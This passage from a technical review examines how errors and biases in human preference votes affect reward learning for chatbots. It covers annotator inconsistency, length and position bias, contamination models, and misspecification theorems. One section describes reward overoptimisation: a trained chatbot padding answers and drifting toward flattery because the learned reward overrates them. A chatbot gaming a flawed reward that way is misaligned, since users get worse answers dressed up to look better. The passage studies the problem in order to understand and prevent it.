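People's tastes may also vary slightly from moment to moment. In a random preference model, each choice correctly follows the tastes of that moment, so someone might be more cautious on one question than on the next. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) compared this model with white noise and with trembles in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, using two samples of 46 people who each made 90 choices. The best-fitting model combined random preferences with a tremble. Trembles became less frequent as people gained experience.

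A value learner should discount trembles, which are slips, but not choices that follow a passing taste, which aren't mistakes. Trembles also became less frequent during the session, so a learner that used a single tremble rate η throughout would trust the early answers too much and the later ones too little.

Trembles can explain rare mistakes that no taste can justify, such as choosing a 90% chance of £10 over a certain £10. Butler and colleagues offered people this choice in their experiment, and hardly anyone made the mistake. White noise predicts frequent errors when options differ little in value, and earlier experiments had already shown that it predicts too many mistakes of this kind. Errors therefore depend on how easily people can see a difference as well as on its size, which fits Xing's separation of value from attention.

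### Noise that depends on the comparison

The main experiment by Butler and colleagues tested whether each lottery has its own level of noise, whatever it is compared with. They offered 138 people a long shot, which was a 25% chance of £40, and a safer bet, which was a 90% chance of £10 for half of them and a 65% chance of £10 for the rest. In separate choices, people weighed each bet against four certain sums, from £4 to £10, and four lotteries with a 10–25% chance of £60. They made every choice at least three times.

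If the long shot is noisier than the safer bet, its share of the choices should fall more gradually as the alternative improves, whatever the alternative is. This happened with the certain sums, but with the £60 lotteries the safer bet's share fell more gradually. Most individuals shifted in the same direction (72% of one half and 74% of the other), while 13% and 15% shifted in the opposite direction. Three repetitions measure each person only roughly, but chance would have split the shifts about evenly.

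People were apparently more consistent when the two options were alike. Varying tastes would explain this, because a change in someone's caution matters a lot when they compare a guaranteed sum with a long shot, but affects two long shots about equally. Butler and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a random preference model and with one other model that adjusts the noise to each pair of options.

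The result is a problem for Boltzmann rationality. A single β implies the same noise for every pair, and even a less restrictive model, which let each lottery have its own noise, was rejected. Citing earlier experiments, Butler and colleagues also consider a constant error rate inadequate in most circumstances. This doesn't contradict the fits of Carbone and Hey, who only asked which of two simple models was better for each person.

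### Asking annotators again

Chatbot annotators are rarely asked the same question twice, so researchers know less about how consistent they are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If a person has the same chance of picking their favoured answer every time, 68% agreement implies a chance of about 80%.

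Agreement was 74% when people had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The Boltzmann model, unlike a fixed error rate, predicts such a difference, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

People can also lose track of what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. This figure doesn't measure how often votes are wrong, because the original choices may have been sound and real annotation doesn't involve swapping them. But it suggests that asking annotators to justify a recorded vote is a poor way to check it.

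### Does inconsistency have a direction?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent annotators' average ratings differed from those of consistent annotators. The averages should match if inconsistent annotators only add random noise. The paper analysed PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

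They first looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and is about 55% in an appendix that uses a much larger set.

Some of the inconsistencies involved identical items. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases and judged that in 25 of them the person probably had no real preference. They selected cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so these examples show how large the swings can be but not how common they are.

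PluriHarms also contained three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two harm ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points, and one person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the wording and how much, if any, would have appeared with identical wording.

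The evidence of direction comes from a separate measure, the inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings on that theme by the variance expected from a random selection of the same annotator's ratings. A low ratio means the annotator rated prompts on that theme similarly.

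Annotators whose inconsistency was below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful than the others did. The correlation between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistency were symmetric noise around a shared view of harm, neither pattern should appear.

But the ratio doesn't measure whether people give the same answer twice. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about storing medicines safely and 95 to a request for a lethal dose will have a high variance on that theme. One who objects to the whole topic and gives 90 to both will look consistent. The correlation could therefore mean that unreliable annotators are too permissive, or that people who judge prompts by topic are stricter. The two groups may also have different values.

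The 13-point shift in average ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to filtering out the most inconsistent annotators is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much. They also report that, in simulations with panels of five annotators, filtering reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That figure seems to combine two separate filters. Their appendix lists 17 reversals with only the more consistent annotators and 11 with only the less consistent ones, which add up to 28 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or 18.7%. Keeping only the more consistent annotators would then reverse about 11%.

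Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't use age, education, politics or personality to predict who would be inconsistent. The ratio varied much more between themes than between people, with a variance of 0.036 compared with 0.008. Excluding a few bad annotators would therefore leave most of the inconsistency in place, though some themes may have higher ratios only because their prompts are more varied.

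### Errors that annotators share

An old experiment that Wu describes gives a cleaner example of directional error. Shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people explained their choices by differences that didn't exist. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer a reward gap of nearly 1.4 between two identical pairs.

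Labellers can also share a mistaken belief. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

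After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash would give the more cautious answers about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so it is unclear which video had the larger effect. The analysis was also limited to answers in which people said they were extremely confident.

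Like the person who takes an ineffective drug, these labellers may be acting on a belief rather than on different values. A learner that doesn't account for the belief will underestimate how much people care about speed.

Length is a harder case, because a longer answer may really be better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 67% of comparisons, but it was also usually longer. For 300 comparisons, the researchers rewrote the lower-quality document to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the amount by which the lawyers' preference for quality exceeded the 50% expected by chance.

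That estimate assumes that extra length helps a good document as much as reduced length hurts it. It also implies that the lawyers chose the worse document slightly more often than not when it was longer. Yang and colleagues warn against treating all of the preference for longer documents as bias, since careful legal work often takes more words to cover exceptions and details.

The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators compared 500 pairs of stories, and their votes showed no significant preference for longer or shorter ones. A fixed length correction that suits legal documents could therefore make a reward model for fiction worse.

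Annotators may also favour agreement. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing votes and found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's stated views (reviewed, with related research, in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). As with longer answers, some of these answers will also be correct.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another shared error, which nobody has yet measured. People who spend long hours reading distressing material may begin to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and approval. If 20% of votes come from people in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall vote shifts by 3 points, however many votes researchers collect. When the vote would otherwise be evenly split and β = 1, this shift adds 0.12 to the estimated reward gap.

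Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to notice. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the votes within each group. They provide only as much information as 48 independent raters, so the margin of error on an even vote is about 14 percentage points instead of 3.

The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and it isn't known whether strain changes preference votes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether votes drift during a session or as people see more disturbing material, after accounting for changes in topic, chatbot version and instructions. Stable votes would be evidence against such an effect. More time on a task doesn't always make answers worse, since people in the lottery experiments of Loomes and colleagues made fewer slips as they went on.

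### Counting noisy labels with an algorithm

Researchers sometimes use software to estimate the error rate of a whole dataset. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab to flag labels that might be wrong.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
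| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These percentages are an algorithm's estimates of how many labels are suspicious, and nobody checked the labels it flagged. Cleanlab compares each label with a trained model's prediction. A mismatch can mean that the annotator made a mistake or had unusual but genuine preferences, that the two answers were about equally good, or that the prediction was wrong.

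How researchers set up the task may also explain part of the range. Pan, Yang and colleagues train models that assess one answer at a time, but a label in HH-RLHF records only which of two answers someone preferred. A good answer that lost to a better one could therefore look mislabelled. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, but this low agreement is just as ambiguous.

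How the flagged votes are interpreted matters if a learner uses their share as ε. With ε = 0.39, Huber contamination allows the clean share behind a 70–30 vote to be anywhere from 51% to 100%. If most of the flagged votes were honest disagreements, the learner would discard nearly all the vote's information about the reward gap.

### Five tests that separate the error models

Researchers can test the error models more directly by repeating items or changing them in controlled ways. The table shows what each model predicts when people's underlying values stay the same.

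| Test | Boltzmann noise | Fixed-rate slips | Contamination | Systematic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item and combine the answers | Errors average out | Errors average out if most answers are right | Up to ε of the answers can stay wrong | The same error returns |
| Compare small and large reward gaps | Errors become rarer as the gap grows | The error rate stays the same | No prediction | Errors can persist at any gap |
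| Compare different people | Errors are independent | Errors are independent | Errors may coincide | People err in the same direction |
| Compare kinds of item | Errors cluster in close calls | Errors are equally common everywhere | Huber's version spreads the bad share evenly; under replacement it can cluster | Errors cluster where the misleading feature appears |
| Change the order or wording | Vote shares stay the same | Vote shares stay the same | Shares can move by a limited amount | Vote shares shift in a predictable direction |

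The repetition test needs a long enough gap between answers for people to forget the first one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items in between, and preferably a separate session. In their example, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project costs another $250. They suggest a minimum of 15–20 repeated items per annotator, but even 20 leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points if the person's true consistency is 70%. Twenty items are enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank reasonably careful annotators.

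To test whether errors shrink as the gap grows, a researcher needs a measure of the gap that doesn't come from the same votes. If the researcher calls a gap large because 95% of people voted one way, the rate of dissent will be low by definition. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids this by using the strength of preference people reported in one session to predict their consistency in another. Money amounts can serve the same purpose in lottery experiments, as long as the researcher has the right theory of how people value them.

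Agreement among annotators can mislead researchers who treat it as a sign of quality. Suppose 20% of votes are wrong. If the errors are independent, three annotators all agree on about 52% of items, and the majority is wrong on about 10%. If all three are misled by the same feature, they agree on every item and are wrong on 20%. A company that selects annotators for high agreement could therefore get more errors in its majority votes.

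Testing whether the order of two answers affects a judgment takes only a second vote with the answers swapped. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) did this with AI judges instead of people. On overall quality, the judges gave consistent verdicts in 70% of comparisons. They chose whichever answer came first both times in 16%, and whichever came second both times in 5%. Random noise alone would make these two figures about equal, so the difference is evidence of a bias towards the first position.

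Researchers can also use an order test to check an assumed value of ε. Suppose 70% of people prefer A when it comes first, but only 45% do when it comes second. If careful voters ignore the order, A's clean share is the same both times, so bad votes must account for the whole 25-point difference. Under Huber contamination, ε must be at least 0.25. Under replacement, it must be at least 0.125, because the adversary can raise A's share by up to ε in one order and lower it by up to ε in the other. The test gives no upper limit on ε because it can't detect bad votes that favour A equally in both orders.

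Randomising the order of the answers mostly solves the problem of bias towards the first answer, because the bias then helps A on half the votes and B on the other half. If some people always choose the first answer, their votes still pull lopsided results towards 50%, much as random label flips do. Randomising doesn't work for length bias, because length is part of the answer.

### When nobody knows the right answer

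Some of these tests measure errors only if someone knows the right answer. Otherwise, a shared bias and a shared preference can produce identical results. If annotators consistently choose longer answers and agree with one another, whatever the order or wording, they may be mistaking length for quality, or they may like detail. Repeating the comparisons or adding more annotators from the same population won't show which.

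Changing the wording can also expose an inconsistency without showing which choice was the mistake. If a person chooses differently when told "90% of patients survive" than when told "10% of patients die", they can't have followed a fixed preference over medical outcomes both times. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, even someone who is perfectly consistent can misunderstand what the researcher means by "helpful", so passing every consistency test doesn't show that a rating is valid.

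Yang and colleagues considered several ways to find an independent standard for legal work. Agreement between lawyers may reflect shared attention to superficial features. The outcome of a case is a poor guide to the quality of a brief, because the facts and the judge also affect who wins. They therefore created differences in quality by instructing the language model to write better or worse documents. This gave them an intended ranking but also made the better documents longer, so they still couldn't separate good judgement from a preference for longer documents.

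Researchers have a clear standard for judging errors when two products are identical, when one lottery is better than another for anyone with reasonable tastes, or when a question has a checkable answer. They can also tell people which reward to pursue, as Ghosal and colleagues did, and count the choices that depart from it. Error rates from such tasks may not apply to votes about tone, fairness or harm, where people have to work out what they value as well as which option provides more of it.

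## What happens when the error model is wrong

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 100 of them the shorter answer is better, each time by 1 point of true reward. The judge follows the Boltzmann model with β = 2. In those 100 pairs, an unbiased judge would pick the better answer 88.1% of the time. But this judge favors longer answers, which makes the longer answer seem 1.5 points better than it is. The shorter answer therefore seems 0.5 points worse than the longer one, and the judge picks it only 26.9% of the time.

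A Boltzmann learner that uses the correct β but doesn't account for the judge's taste for length calculates a gap of ln(0.269/0.731)/2, or −0.5. This matches the gap the judge perceived, but it ranks the two answers in the wrong order. More votes would only increase the learner's confidence in that ranking.

An epsilon-greedy learner also favors the wrong ranking. With η = 0.1, each disagreement lowers a ranking's log-likelihood by ln 19. The wrong ranking agrees with 73.1% of the votes and the right one with 26.9%, so the wrong one gains (0.731 − 0.269) × ln 19, or 1.36 nats, per comparison. Over 100 comparisons it gains 136 nats. Capping the penalty for each disagreement protects a learner from rare blunders, but not when most of the votes are wrong, as they are here.

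### Votes that are missing

Contamination models allow for bad data of any kind, but Huber contamination covers this bias only if ε is at least 0.695. Huber's adversary can add votes but can't remove any. With ε = 0.1, at least 79 of every 100 votes on these pairs (90% of 88.1) would have to favour the shorter answer, and only 27 do. The bias adds wrong votes, but it also removes about 61 correct ones. A learner that assumes ε = 0.1 puts the gap between −0.73 and −0.43, a range that excludes the true value.

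This calculation assumes that bad votes fall evenly on all kinds of pairs. If the bad source could also choose which pairs appear in the data, and the learner did not know how common each kind should be, an ε of 0.07 would be enough. Developers usually know which pairs they sent out, so this exception rarely applies.

A replacement adversary can turn correct votes into wrong ones. Rewriting 61 of the 1,000 votes reproduces the bias, so the truth is possible under replacement contamination once ε reaches 0.061. But almost everything else is also possible. With ε = 0.1, the adversary could have rewritten all 100 votes on these pairs, so the learner can conclude nothing about them. The same is true of any other group of 100 pairs.

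Methods that settle such doubts in favour of the majority can make matters worse. Suppose a learner uses trimming, which discards the votes that fit worst, and may discard up to 50 of the 1,000. It can make the biased ranking fit perfectly by dropping the 27 correct votes for shorter answers and about six stray votes elsewhere. Making the true ranking fit perfectly would require dropping 79 votes, which exceeds the limit, so the learner discards the correct minority. R3M's cap on each vote's influence would widen the wrong gap from −0.5 to about −0.75 at λ = 0.5.

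### A better judge on average

Suppose that in the other 900 pairs the better answer is the longer one, again with a true gap of 1. The judge's taste for length now raises the perceived gap to 2.5, so the judge picks the better answer 99.3% of the time. Over all 1,000 pairs, the biased judge is right 92.1% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an unbiased one. A developer who compared their accuracy on a random sample of votes would choose the biased judge.

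The learner's fit would not reveal the problem either. If the reward function includes a weight for length, the Boltzmann model reproduces these votes exactly by setting that weight to 1.5, when the true weight is 0. The learner then misranks every pair in which the better answer is shorter. These make up 10% of the pairs, so a guarantee that it misranks at most 10% would hold. If the chatbot's users then switched to their phones, and the shorter answer became the better one in half the pairs, the error rate would rise to 50% without any change in the learner.

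### Training on the wrong reward

Developers fit a reward function in order to optimise it, and optimisation pushes a chatbot towards the answers that the function overrates. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace this step with the standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF. The trained chatbot gives answer y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ),

where π_ref is the chatbot before this training, r is the fitted reward, and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from π_ref. A small λ means strong optimisation.

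The table compares training on the true gap of 1 with training on the learned gap of −0.5 for one of the 100 pairs, assuming the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer.

| λ | Share of better answers, true reward | Share of better answers, learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 48% |
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.7% |

Stronger optimisation helps when the reward function is right, but it also increases the harm from a wrong one. The judge still chose the better answer about a quarter of the time, but the strongly optimised chatbot almost never gives the better answer.

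Small biases grow in the same way. The 0.12 shift in the earlier example of strained raters multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ). At λ = 0.1 the factor is 3.3, so an answer that would otherwise appear half the time appears 77% of the time.

A chatbot in training can also write answers unlike any the judges have seen. In the length example, padding an answer by the length difference in the judged pairs adds 1.5 points to the learned reward. If the padding also lowers real quality by 1 point, the learned reward still rises by 0.5. If the reward function is linear in length, doubling the padding doubles the gain, and the data contain nothing from which the learner could infer a limit.

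Real training falls short of the perfect optimiser that the formula describes. Whether answers get longer overall also depends on the covariance between length and learned reward across everything the chatbot might write. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Shapira and colleagues' formal analysis of flattery, in which this kind of covariance determines the direction of drift. They also cite experiments by Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth. As training went on, the learned reward kept rising after the stand-in's score had begun to fall.

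### A tiny quirk that reverses the estimate

The taste for length causes a large error in the model of the judge. Hong and colleagues study what happens when the model is nearly right. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average drop in the log-probability of the person's actions when the assumed model replaces the true one.

Their negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose true reward parameters are far from the ones the learner infers. The squared error is more than half its largest possible value.

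Their construction changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions. In their simplest example, someone sets a dial to a number between 0 and 1. People whose taste parameter θ is near 0 like low settings, and people whose θ is near 1 like high ones. A Boltzmann learner that sees a single setting, at the top of the dial, infers that θ is near 1.

Now suppose that people with θ below 0.001 vastly overrate a tiny range at the top of the dial, so that they are about a billion times as likely to choose it as the Boltzmann model predicts. If this range is a trillionth of the dial wide, they still choose it only about six times in 10,000, so the quirk hardly changes their behaviour. But a learner whose error model included the quirk would infer from a setting in that range that θ is near 0.

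The theorem requires every recorded action to be the person's single most likely one. With continuous actions, this doesn't make the data typical, because the peak of the probability density can be so narrow that the person almost never lands on it. In the dial example, a person with the quirk would produce such a recording about once in 1,700 attempts, and a recording with several such actions would be far rarer. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial. It shows that a model's closeness to the person's behaviour doesn't by itself guarantee anything about a particular dataset, which is a weaker claim than that nearly correct models usually fail.

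### A condition that limits the damage

Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. Think of the log-likelihood as a hill over all possible reward parameters, with its summit at the learner's estimate. Strong log-concavity means that the hill curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, so it has one summit and no flat ridges. Hong and colleagues then prove that

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × model error,

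where the model error is the KL divergence at the true reward, averaged over the situations the person visits. With c = 0.5 and a model error of 0.01 nats, the squared error is at most 0.04, so the error is at most 0.2. Because the bound is on the square, a model 100 times as accurate reduces the bound on the error itself only tenfold.

With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound. Let F(θ) be the learner's average loss, which is minus the log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. At the true parameters θ\*, F exceeds its lowest conceivable value by exactly the model error. The learner's estimate θ̃ minimises F, so F(θ\*) − F(θ̃) is at most the model error. If F curves upwards at a rate of at least c, this difference is also at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². Combining the two inequalities gives the bound. This argument uses only the curvature of the assumed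 model, which the learner can calculate, whereas Hong and colleagues also assume that the person's real behaviour is log-concave.

The bound is useful only if c is not too small. For Boltzmann votes on one reward gap, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), where p is the vote share, so it is smallest where votes are most lopsided. With β = 1, the factor 2/c is about 10 if no gap is larger than 1, about 300 if gaps can reach 5, and about 44,000 if they can reach 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the stakes are high, as in the example of the dangerous answer and the misclicks.

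Flat ridges are also common. A vote between two equally long answers gives no information about the weight on length, so its likelihood is flat in that direction and c is 0. Hong and colleagues state the assumption for each choice separately, and in that form it fails for any choice between two options when the reward has more than one feature. The argument above requires only that the average likelihood over the whole dataset be curved, and varied comparisons can make it so.

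Log-concavity can fail more seriously when one action serves several goals. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up leads to the larger of two rewards, θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up may therefore have a low θ or a high one, so the likelihood has two peaks. Everyday behaviour is often ambiguous in the same way. A person who walks to a street with a gym and a bakery may love exercise or cake, and a learner with a slightly wrong model may infer the wrong preference.

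The bound doesn't guarantee accurate learning in the length example, because the model error there isn't small. It is about 1.0 nats per comparison on the 100 pairs where the better answer is shorter and 0.10 on the other 900, for an average of 0.19. The squared error in the length weight is 2.25.

### Tests on grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues also work out how large the model error can be for two particular biases. For someone who discounts the future at the wrong rate, they bound it by

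2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)],

where γ̃ is the discount factor that the learner assumes and γ\* is the person's own. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500 nats, far too much to reassure anyone. The bound shows that the error shrinks to zero as the two factors converge, but experiments have to show how large it is in practice.

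Their first experiments used three 8 × 4 grids. A simulated person could walk past deadly lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1. 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and took the dangerous route too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. As the bias grew, the model error and the error in the inferred reward grew together, and small model errors led to small reward errors.

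The researchers found the same pattern in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. One set of simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and another had not finished learning the game.

They then recorded ten people playing a simplified version. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a naive learner would infer the wrong location for the pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human model. They gave the learner a mixture of this model and near-perfect play, and gradually raised the human model's share. The reward estimate improved as the share rose, with no sign of a sudden large error.

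These results are encouraging about small model errors, but the tests were easy. Each task had a single unknown number within a known range, so the learner had no second feature, such as length, to confuse with the first. The experiment with human data also moved the model straight towards the truth. A researcher who improves a model without knowing the truth may fix one bias and leave another that used to cancel it.

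### Mistakes that leave the best action in place

Some wrong error models still let a learner reach the most important conclusion, which is what policies are best. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identify these models for a learner with unlimited data. A Boltzmann learner infers a reward function with the correct best policies whenever the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one. If the person's most likely action is sometimes wrong, the learner is no longer guaranteed to infer such a reward function.

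Epsilon-greedy people pass this test because they choose the best action most often. The judge who favors length fails it, as does anyone else whose bias is strong enough to reverse a majority of their choices, even if the bias is mild elsewhere. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes perfect choice isn't robust to any misspecification.

A learner that identifies the best action may still misrank the others. The epsilon-greedy diner with η = 0.1 orders the second-best soup and the bleach equally often, so a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that both are 3.3 points worse than the favourite. If the favourite runs out, the learner will have no reason to prefer the other soup to bleach. Skalse and Abate prove that the only mistake a Boltzmann learner can make and still be sure of ranking all policies correctly is to assume the wrong β.

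A wrong assumption about how people discount future rewards is more dangerous. Suppose a reward function gives 990 points for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. A visit is worth 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0 points to someone who multiplies future rewards by 0.99 per step, so these terms don't affect their behaviour. The same visit is worth 10 points to someone whose factor is 0.98, or 10,000 if both terms are 1,000 times as large. A learner can't tell from behaviour whether a reward function contains terms like these. This is harmless if the learner has the right discount factor, but a slightly wrong one can make it badly misjudge the value of visiting the room.

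Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, turn this into a general result. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite ranking. Unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, or if the learner is wrong about how actions change the environment, there is no guarantee that the learned reward function will be less than 0.5 from the true one.

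They also prove that no continuous error model, including Boltzmann rationality, is robust to small changes in behaviour. For example, with β = 1, a nearly indifferent person picks A over B 50.25% of the time if A is worth 0.01 more to them, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less, so a half-point change in behaviour reverses the inferred ranking. The reversal can matter, because someone who cares a great deal but chooses erratically would produce the same choices.

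These results look much more pessimistic than those of Hong and colleagues, and Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier work directly. Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between parameters. Doubling every reward can make this distance large without changing any decision. The distance stays small when a set of tiny rewards is reversed, even though that changes every decision. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which rules out hidden payments like those in the room.

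The two sets of results can both be true. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including very strange ones, and a single bad case is enough to defeat a guarantee. They acknowledge that a learner may escape some of their negative results if it has reliable prior knowledge, such as knowing that only a few events carry any reward. In the grids and the lunar lander, this prior knowledge is extreme, since only one number is unknown. A neural network trained to score chatbot answers is much less restricted, so the negative results are harder to dismiss there.

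A learner can also be wrong about which options people had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that Freedman and colleagues found cases in which this kind of error is catastrophic. Steinhardt and Evans explain that a learner that wrongly believes someone could have taken an action may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid that action.

### Goals that take 100 days

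Steinhardt and Evans give one reason a model can predict behaviour well and still get values badly wrong. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that accounts for the plan could predict all of them, but if it gets the details wrong and predicts rest on two of the working days, its accuracy falls to 98%, lower than that of the model with the absurd account of the person's values.

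Hong and colleagues would call the likelihood here nearly flat. A huge change in the reward function alters the prediction for only one day in 100, so a small model error can change the estimate a lot. The problem gets worse as plans get longer.

One objection is that the details of real behaviour give clues to people's plans. A student revising for an exam concentrates on the topics that will come up, unlike someone who reads textbooks for fun, so a learner that understood the student's plan would predict more of what the student does. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but doubt that understanding the plan always leads to better predictions. They give the example of language modelling, where simple models that predicted each word from the few before it did better for a long time than models built on grammatical structure.

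They also simulate procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 point for writing it and gets a reward R for finishing it, and R falls very slightly with each day of delay. If she were rational, she would write it on the first day or not at all. The learner estimates R using a model in which Alice acts optimally apart from Boltzmann noise, whose level it also estimates.

After watching Alice put the work off for six days, this learner is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. Then she writes it on the last possible day. The learner's estimate of R jumps back to about where it started, because it now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise, so it has learned almost nothing from watching her for nine days. A second learner also considers hyperbolic discounting, a bias that gives extra weight to immediate downsides, and it never becomes confident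 that Alice doesn't care.

### What simulated biases cost

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known rewards and biases to measure how much a wrong error model harms value learning. To produce the biases, they started from the equation a perfect planner solves, which sets the value of a situation to the best available sum of immediate and future reward, and changed one part at a time.

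Changing the probabilities produced optimists, pessimists and people who misjudged their control over events. Changing the discounting produced several kinds of short-sightedness. Other changes made people fear losses more than they valued gains, or judge an experience by its most intense moment. The researchers then ran exact Bayesian inference in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions.

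The learner's score was its log loss, which is minus the log of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A learner that starts with equal probabilities on all 64 possible reward functions and ignores the data has a loss of ln 64, or about 4.2 nats. When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 and the person had a different bias, its loss was often higher than if it had ignored the data.

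A wrong model of the biases harmed inference far more than the biases themselves. When the learner was given an exact model of the bias, it usually inferred the reward about as well as it did from a perfect planner. With enough data, it did better than that for at least one strength of every type of bias except the one based on losses and gains.

A simulated driving task shows how this is possible. A car has to merge into a lane, and the learner tries to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. The planning horizon is the number of steps the driver looks ahead.

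| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained (nats) | Similarity of inferred and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

A driver who looks seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four reward functions, so the learner finds out almost nothing about which one the driver has. Short-sighted drivers also merge if they care little about speed. If they care a lot, they try to overtake by leaving the road, and the learner can infer from this mistake that they value speed.

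A known bias toward longer answers can be useful for the same reason. Suppose the shorter answer is better by 2 points and β = 2. Unbiased judges would choose it 98% of the time, and votes that lopsided are a poor guide to the size of the gap. If judges favor the longer answer by 1.5 points, the share falls to 73%. A learner given the size of this bias can add it back, and each vote then carries about 11 times as much information about the gap.

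Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That would work only if they did so in the way the robot expected, because the advantage depends on the robot knowing the bias. The researchers found this advantage by testing many strengths of each bias and picking the best. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

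The learner doesn't need to know the bias perfectly to avoid the worst losses. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even a learner that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another did better. Hong and colleagues similarly found that inferred rewards become more accurate as the model of the person does.

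### When fitting β helps

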